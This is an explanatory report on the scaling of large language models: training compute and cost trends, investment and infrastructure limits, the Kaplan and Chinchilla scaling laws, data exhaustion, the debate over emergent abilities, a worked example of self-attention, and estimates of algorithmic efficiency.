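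GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fits the later estimates of growth well. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5 times a year gives 3 × 10²⁵. This is a weak test because the researchers calculated those rates from data that included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch got growth rates from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, depending on which models it included. A forecaster in mid-2020 could therefore have expected anything from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

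### More chips, longer runs and better chips

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by how long they run. Epoch AI measured each of these for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of training 1.53-fold and the speed of the chips 1.41-fold. Together, these amount to growth of about 3.6-fold a year, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch measured directly, because some of the data is missing for certain models.

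Because the three rates multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributed. More chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer training for a third and faster chips for a little over a quarter. Faster chips alone would have doubled training compute about every two years, which is close to the pace before 2010. The faster growth since then came mostly from developers buying more chips and training models for longer.

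### The cost of training a model

A developer can use the same chips for many models, so the cost of training one model can include either the full price of the hardware or only the value it lost during training. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates both. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy. The value it lost during the final training run, plus electricity, came to about $40 million. This second figure assumes that chips lose about 28% of their value in the first year as better ones come out. The same calculation gives $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023.

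By this second measure, the cost of training a frontier model grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, the researchers also estimated costs from cloud rental prices for chips. These estimates were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. If costs kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, a single training run would cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Amodei, by then the chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to that on one run the same year.

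The hardware cost of developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run, rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4. Researchers' and engineers' pay and equity made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost for the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, while electricity made up only 2% to 6%.

The $800 million figure matters more to a company trying to enter the field, because a developer has to buy the chips, or find a partner that owns them, before it has a model to sell.

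### Where the money came from

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations, and in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster of chips that Microsoft provided. In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft announced a further investment. News reports put it at $10 billion, about twelve times the cost of GPT-4's hardware.

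Other investors followed in 2023, when Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion and Google promised it up to $2 billion. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* counted $25.2 billion of private investment that year in generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images). This was nearly eight times the 2022 total, even though private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly.

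The start-up Inflection AI is an example of how quickly companies turned money into computing power. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. By November it had trained a model using 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Inflection still could not keep up, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff.

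Much of the money ended up with Nvidia. Its sales to data centres rose from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $47.5 billion the next year and $115 billion the year after. The combined computing power of AI chips sold by all makers each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

Each better model attracted customers and made investors more willing to pay for the next one. Its developer spent the money on more compute, which produced a still better model. Competition made it risky for any one company to stop. Revenue has grown quickly enough to keep investors interested. Epoch AI found that the leading AI companies' combined revenue rose more than ninefold over 2023 and 2024. It also found that, after passing $1 billion a year, OpenAI's revenue grew by 3.4 times a year and Anthropic's by 10 times, although Anthropic's growth slowed to about 7 times a year from July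 2025.

Costs also rose, so the companies still needed outside money. In December 2025 Anthropic's optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to figures Epoch AI took from the news site The Information. Revenue would therefore cover a little less than half of the company's spending. The outside money would stop if investors decided that the next model would not earn enough, and they have become choosier. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic benefited from a reputation for discipline.

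### Limits on further growth

Even with unlimited money, developers could not keep lengthening their training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. The reason is that a developer who starts early is stuck with early methods and chips. Suppose a model has to be ready on a certain date, and training begins T years before. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve by 3 times a year and chips by 1.35 times for the same price, so that waiting a year makes each unit of training time g = 3 × 1.35 ≈ 4 times as productive. The value of the whole run is then proportional to

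T × g^(−T).

A longer run increases the first factor and reduces the second. The product is largest when T = 1/ln g, which is about 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. (This assumes that the developer cannot switch to better methods or chips halfway through.)

If recent trends continue, training runs will reach that length around May 2027, though Epoch's 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029. If compute is growing by 5 times a year and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, growth would then drop to about 3.6 times a year unless developers added chips faster.

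The supply of chips is growing too slowly to easily sustain fivefold yearly growth in the computing power used to train the biggest AI models. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Longer training runs bring this to 3.5 times a year, and the rest has to come from using a larger share of the world's chips for the biggest model. That share would have to double about every two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI computing power goes to other uses, so the share has some room to grow, but it cannot keep doubling for long. The same analysis notes that producing chips much faster would require dramatic changes in the economy, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

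Electricity is a small part of the cost but may be harder to get than money. The power needed to train a frontier model doubles every year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Power use grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more work with the same energy. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and a data centre of that size takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calculated that the sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts under discussion for 2030 would allow training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

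That is at least 500 times the compute of GPT-4. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. At the current pace of growth, 5 times a year, the largest run would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2027 and 3 × 10²⁹ in mid-2029. After that, developers would need bigger sites than those plans included, or would have to spread one training run over several sites.

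### Growth and spending in 2026

None of these limits had clearly slowed the growth by late 2026. In November, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, the same rate it found for leading language models in 2024. The cost of training is now rising more slowly, by 3.5 times a year. The gap is about what cheaper computing would produce, since a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023.

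The growth is less smooth from one model to the next. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, a growth rate of 3.9 times a year over the 28 months between them. But OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. That estimate covers only the final training run, and the company's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. As developers use more of their compute for experiments, the size of the final run becomes a poorer measure of the effort that went into a model.

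Data centres have grown about as quickly as training runs. Epoch AI found that the record for a single data centre's computing power had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record that month was equivalent to about 80,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023. By November 2026 it was equivalent to 1.5 million, at Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre in December 2025 could have completed more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. AI chips worldwide then had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

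AI companies also need these chips to answer their users' questions, and their compute bills have risen accordingly. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure, more than 20 times the $433 million it paid in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026.

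The hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, are doing most of the building. In April, Axios expected them to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026 and still be unable to meet the demand for compute. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, 2026). These totals cover all the companies' capital spending, including some projects that have little to do with AI. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

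An increase of 80% in a year is very large for companies of this size, but the cost of training a frontier model has been rising much faster. The companies are also running short of cash to pay for the expansion themselves. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that the expansion had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow by late October. They can cover the gap from savings or by borrowing, but further growth at this pace increasingly depends on lenders.

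## Scaling laws and training data

Lenders and investors are betting that models will keep improving as they get bigger. Since 2020 developers have had unusually good evidence for this from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that use a model's number of parameters, training data and training compute to estimate how well it will predict text. The formulas have held up well as models grew enormously, although researchers had to correct the most influential advice drawn from them. They are much less useful for predicting which tasks a model will be able to do.

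### What the laws predict

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. At each position in a test passage, researchers take the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token and calculate −ln p. The loss is the average of these values. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 1, its loss would be 0. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and at 0.1 it would be 2.30.

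No model can get to 0 on ordinary text, because a sentence that begins "My sister's name is" can continue in thousands of ways.

### The 2020 laws and their advice

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the measurements that made scaling laws famous. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. When only one factor limited a model's performance, its loss followed a simple formula in that factor.

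| Factor | Formula | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | L = (N₀/N)^0.076 | 5% lower loss |
| Training tokens (D) | L = (D₀/D)^0.095 | 6% lower loss |
| Training compute (C) | L = (C₀/C)^0.050 | 3% lower loss |

The constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ depend on details such as how the software splits text into tokens. The compute formula assumes that the developer divides compute between parameters and tokens in the best way.

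Under formulas of this type, called power laws, each doubling lowers the loss by the same percentage. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The improvement is slow but very dependable, since the compute trend held over a factor of 100 million. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys the literature, reports that nearly every study fitting a plain power law got an exponent of about 0.05, which matches this rate.

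The shape of a network had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A developer with a bigger budget therefore had little reason to redesign its network, and mainly had to decide how to divide the money between more parameters and more text.

Kaplan and colleagues favoured using additional compute mainly to train larger models. They found that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is the training compute, and the best amount of data in proportion to C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. They reasoned that large models learn more from each token, so training a very large model and stopping early seemed to take less compute than training a small one until it stopped improving.

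The industry did roughly what the paper recommended. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. All three were trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer, so the largest had only about one training token for every two parameters.

### Chinchilla

DeepMind researchers then found that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In their clearest experiment, they fixed the compute at one of nine levels and varied the size of the model. A smaller model uses less compute per token, so it could be trained on more text with the same total compute. At each level, the loss was lowest at an intermediate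 size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones were trained on too little text.

The best model size for a given amount of compute, C, grew in proportion to C^0.49, and the best amount of training data grew in proportion to C^0.51. A second method gave an exponent of 0.50 for both. A developer who doubles the number of parameters should therefore double the number of training tokens too. This came to about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

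Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of any combination of size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

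To test the advice, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. The formula gives the following losses for the two models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
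| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.03, but its additional training text lowers it by 0.09. The net reduction looks small next to the total loss, most of which is unavoidable, but it is almost a fifth of the loss that developers can reduce.

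Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a 57-subject exam, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. With a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it also needed about a quarter of the arithmetic to generate each token. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a newer training procedure that helps on its own, and DeepMind had only these two models to compare at that scale, so the loss minima in the smaller experiments are stronger evidence for the rule.

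The two teams gave different advice partly because they ran their experiments differently. Training adjusts the weights in steps that get smaller towards the end, and much of the final improvement comes as the steps shrink. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule of step sizes for every run and took some readings before the steps had shrunk. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the estimated balance between size and data. Most of the OpenAI models were also very small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies that also attribute the difference to a fixed warm-up period at the start of training and to a parameter count that left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small network. It estimates that the new balance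 had cut the compute developers needed by a factor of 3.7 by 2023.

### An error in the Chinchilla formula

For a model on Chinchilla's scale, the published formula gave an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's other two methods gave 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. To find out why, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the results from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour.

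The original constants fitted these points badly, and the published margins of error were so narrow that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them. One cause was that DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% because D is so large. The other was that the software searching for the best constants had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team confirmed.

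The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, the formula gives a recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. This now agrees with the rest of the paper, so the correction strengthened the practical advice.

The new constants change some conclusions. They halve the gap between the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla, which become 2.00 and 1.97. Under the old constants, no model trained on 300 billion tokens could have matched Chinchilla, however large, because the loss from limited data alone (0.251) exceeds Chinchilla's combined loss from limited size and limited data (0.246). Under the new constants, a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters could match it, using nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. Even the new constants are rough, and the standard error of B is more than half its value.

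Researchers are still improving the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan and colleagues linked size and data. This cut the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds on one large set of training runs, but made little difference to the most distant predictions.

### How developers used the laws

A company can afford to train its largest model only once, so it needs to know beforehand whether the run is worth the money. For GPT-4, OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method, each with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses, where C is compute and c is the loss that more compute cannot remove. Shortly after the main run began, OpenAI used the formula to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data, and the prediction was very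 accurate.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the final run cost about $40 million. At the same rate, a test run 10,000 times smaller would cost about $4,000, which is little to spend on checking a purchase of this size. The prediction also helps engineers during the final run, because a loss that rises above the predicted value suggests a mistake.

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's programming skill, measured by the share of HumanEval problems it would solve. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

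Developers soon went well beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, about 210 per parameter for the version with 70 billion parameters and almost 1,900 for the version with 8 billion. This is consistent with the Chinchilla result, because Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, while a company also pays every time someone uses the model. According to the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss by training on 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute, but each answer would take half as much. A company with hundreds of millions of users would quickly recover the extra training cost.

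### How much text is left

Both the Chinchilla rule and the preference for small, heavily trained models increased the demand for text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020 and Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024, a fiftyfold increase. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) found that the training sets of language models had grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2010, and examined when developers would run out of public text written by people.

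The researchers based their estimate of the supply of text on Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the pages hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they settled on 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Studies of filtering suggest that developers do best if they discard 60% to 90% of web text, even after removing duplicates. But they can train on the remaining text several times, although each pass improves the model less than the one before. The researchers assumed that repetition could make the text worth up to five times its actual size. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

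Demand follows from the scaling laws. Training compute is about 6ND, and a model with 20 tokens per parameter has N = D/20, so

D = √(20C/6).

For GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this gives about 8 trillion tokens. Because the optimal amount of data grows with the square root of compute, a fivefold increase in compute over a year requires only 2.2 times as much data, which is close to the growth rate that Villalobos and colleagues found in practice.

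"Will we run out of data?" (2024) projected that a single training run would use the whole supply of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. If developers trained on five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, the supply would run out about a year earlier.

That forecast still looked reasonable in December 2026. Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If all of that had gone into predicting text at 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have needed 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the supply. If demand grew by a factor of 2.2 a year from there, it would reach 400 trillion in mid-2028. The real date could easily be different, because heavily trained small models use up text sooner, while the other kinds of training that companies now put compute into use less of it. The *International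 AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), published in February, still listed data among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030.

Running out of public text would not necessarily stop progress, because developers have other sources:

- Models can write text for other models. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Elsewhere the results are mixed, and models trained repeatedly on their own output can become repetitive and unrealistic.
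- Private messages and closed social media platforms might raise the total to 3,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and using it would be a serious violation of people's privacy.
- Companies could pay people to write. Ten million people typing for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

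Text written by models seems the most promising of these. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably overcome the shortage by using such text, training on other kinds of data, such as scientific databases, and finding methods that let models learn more from each token. If developers rely on text written by models, progress will probably be fastest in subjects where a computer can check the answers, which fits the pattern in METR's and Epoch AI's recent measurements.

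### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A loss of 1.94 does not show whether a language model can add. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing, while models above a certain size did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models.

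On a set of arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands how a word is used in a sentence, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues, who had built GPT-3, suspected that its basic design was to blame. Chinchilla failed too, but more scale eventually solved the problem. Google's PaLM kept the same basic design and scored clearly above chance, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

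If abilities really appear without warning, dangerous ones might too, which is why the question matters to people who want to slow AI development.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps in ability come mostly from how researchers score the answers. If a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

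| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

An improvement from 50% to 80% per token hardly shows up in the score for whole answers. The smaller improvement from 80% to 95% then raises that score from 11% to 60%. A researcher who looks only at whole answers sees an ability appear from almost nowhere, while one who counts wrong tokens sees steady progress the entire time. (The tokens in a real answer are not independent, but the argument needs only a rough approximation.)

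Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on whole answers jumped as the models grew, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. When the researchers added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. Earlier tests had been too short to show this, because a model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

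"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the original examples of emergent abilities. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One requires the answer to match exactly. The other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the option the model rates most likely is correct, so a model can improve steadily for a long time without scoring any points. On tasks where the performance of Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities the models gave to each option.

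Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can hide gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss fell steadily while the scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that this was the full explanation, because it did not let anyone predict when the scores would rise.

That objection is a good one, because a bank cannot use a sum with one wrong digit, so the jump in whole answers is real for anyone who depends on them. It is also much easier to find a measure that improved smoothly after the fact than to choose the right one in advance. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast is probably the best example of choosing in advance. The company tracked the logarithm of the success rate, which changes visibly even when the rate is very low, and excluded problems whose success rate it could not measure.

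### What later research found

Some jumps remain even with gradual scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the probability models gave to the right answers on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice benchmarks, did not begin to improve until the loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied small networks that learned addition from different random starting weights. The results fell into two clusters, even on a measure with no all-or-nothing cutoff. Two networks of the same size can therefore end up with quite different abilities, so a chart with one model at each size may show a jump that is partly due to luck.

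*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all cases of emergence. It points to sharp changes in continuous measures and in networks' internal workings during a single training run. Those changes are good evidence that networks can learn some things abruptly, but weaker evidence about the original claim, which compared finished models of different sizes. This is because a large model learns thousands of skills, and many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve.

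Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about the most famous examples, especially arithmetic. Wei and colleagues were right that the general trend is a poor guide to particular abilities, and the evidence for this has grown stronger. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance jumped, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend.

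Small changes in the test could also alter the pattern. On a set of common-sense questions, performance went up and down in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different networks and a different number of answer choices. OpenAI was similarly surprised by a task on which its earlier models got worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed that trend and did much better.

Predictions may improve with better methods. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict how a model's scores would develop, instead of looking for a single formula. Its average error across 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve, and it also worked on types of model that were not in its training data. But a method that is accurate on average can still be wrong about an important task, and the study covered only tasks that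 people had already thought to test.

A further difficulty is that after a model has learned to predict text, developers now train it to follow instructions and to reason before releasing it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which this later training produced large differences between models that had started with similar amounts of compute.

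## Better algorithms and training methods

Developers also improved their models in ways that needed little or no extra computing power. Better algorithms, above all the transformer, let a training run of a given size produce a better text predictor. New methods of post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, then turned text predictors into assistants that follow instructions and work through problems step by step. At first, post-training used very little computing power. Researchers still disagree widely about how much computing power the better algorithms saved.

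### Self-attention, step by step

To understand "The dog ate because it was hungry", a reader has to connect "it" with the dog. A transformer makes such connections through self-attention, a calculation that updates each token using information from the others.

The network represents each token as a vector, which is just a list of numbers (512 of them in the smaller of the two models that Vaswani and colleagues built). The attention calculation ignores word order, so the network first adds a pattern of numbers to each vector to mark its position. Otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give the same results. To update "it", the network then goes through these steps:

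1. It multiplies every token's vector by three grids of weights, which gives each token three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much the tokens affect each other, and the values hold the information that passes between them.
2. It compares the query of "it" with the key of each token by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. This sum is their dot product. If the query is (1, 2, 0, 1) and the key of "dog" is (2, 2, 1, 0), the dot product is 2 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 6.
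3. It divides each dot product by √d_k, where d_k is the length of the key. Here that is √4 = 2.
4. It turns the results into weights that add up to 100%, using a function called softmax. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each result and divides by the total.
5. It multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds everything up, and uses the sum to update the vector for "it".

With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

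| Token | Dot product with the query of "it" | Divided by 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 3.6% |
| dog | 6 | 3 | 73.0% |
| ate | 2 | 1 | 9.9% |
| because | 0 | 0 | 3.6% |
| it | 2 | 1 | 9.9% |

Most of the new information in "it" therefore comes from "dog". The table leaves out "was" and "hungry" because a language model learns by predicting the next token, and it would learn nothing if it could look ahead. The network blocks later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. For a whole passage at once, the formula is

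Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V,

where Q, K and V are tables with one token's query, key or value in each row.

Training sets the grids, as it does the network's other weights, so nobody writes a rule that links "it" to "dog". Dividing by √d_k helps training. Longer vectors tend to have larger dot products, and large scores give nearly all the weight to one token. Even in this small example, "dog" would get 96% of the weight without the division. Small changes to the grids then make almost no difference to the output, which gives the training procedure little information about how to adjust them.

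A single set of attention weights can capture only one kind of connection, so each layer of the smaller model runs eight of these calculations side by side, each with its own grids. Vaswani and colleagues found that the calculations learned to do different jobs, and that many seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence.

### Why the transformer suited GPUs

By 2017, researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks, then the standard design for text. The transformer's inventors dropped the recurrent part. A recurrent network goes through a text in order and updates a running summary after every token. It cannot process token 500 until it has finished token 499, which leaves much of a GPU idle. Self-attention doesn't have this dependency, so a GPU can calculate all the dot products in a layer at the same time.

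Self-attention also shortens the path between distant tokens. It connects token 1 directly to token 500, whereas a recurrent network has to preserve information from token 1 through 499 updates before it can affect token 500.

The number of comparisons, however, grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and one of 2,000 tokens has four million. According to Vaswani and colleagues, self-attention still takes less arithmetic than a recurrent layer when the text has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers, as most sentences in translation did. The speed-up also applies mainly to training, because a finished transformer writes its answers one token at a time.

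Even the smaller translation model, which took 12 hours to train on eight GPUs, beat a combination of several networks that had used 23 times as much compute.

### How much training compute better algorithms saved

A saving like this is an improvement in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a model needs less training compute to reach the same level of performance. If a new method halves the compute needed, efficiency has doubled.

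In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that newer networks could be trained to match AlexNet at image recognition with 44 times less compute than in 2012. The compute required had halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same amount of computing 11 times cheaper over the period. Together, the two savings would have cut the cost of matching AlexNet by a factor of about 480. Efficiency improved faster in translation, where the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

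Hernandez and Brown had few data points and warned that the trend might not hold for other tasks. Their method also does not count the progress made when a system does something for the first time, so AlexNet, one of the biggest advances in the field's history, serves only as the starting point.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied mostly on published results instead of training old and new designs again. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which a model's effective size and effective data grow with its date of publication:

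N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

N and D are the actual numbers of parameters and training tokens, Y is the model's date in years, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are rates of improvement. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at a rate of a + b even when a developer adds no chips. On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months).

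The study also produced a much-quoted estimate that improvements in algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to using 22,000 times more compute. This implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved slightly faster, about every seven and a half months. The researchers were wary of the number because nothing in their data showed a saving of even 10,000 times. Better methods and bigger budgets also tended to arrive together, which makes it hard to separate their effects statistically.

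Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, but could not reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency at that scale. Together, the changes they tested made a transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the most common type of recurrent network. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the innovations must overlap. When they allowed for improvements they could not test, such as better data, the total gain rose to about 76-fold.

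Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the size of the models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolated this gap to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the amount of compute they give for notable models in 2023, where an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Training on more text per parameter, in line with the Chinchilla result, multiplies the gain by 3.7, and smaller changes bring the total to 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the extra text account for 88% of that total.

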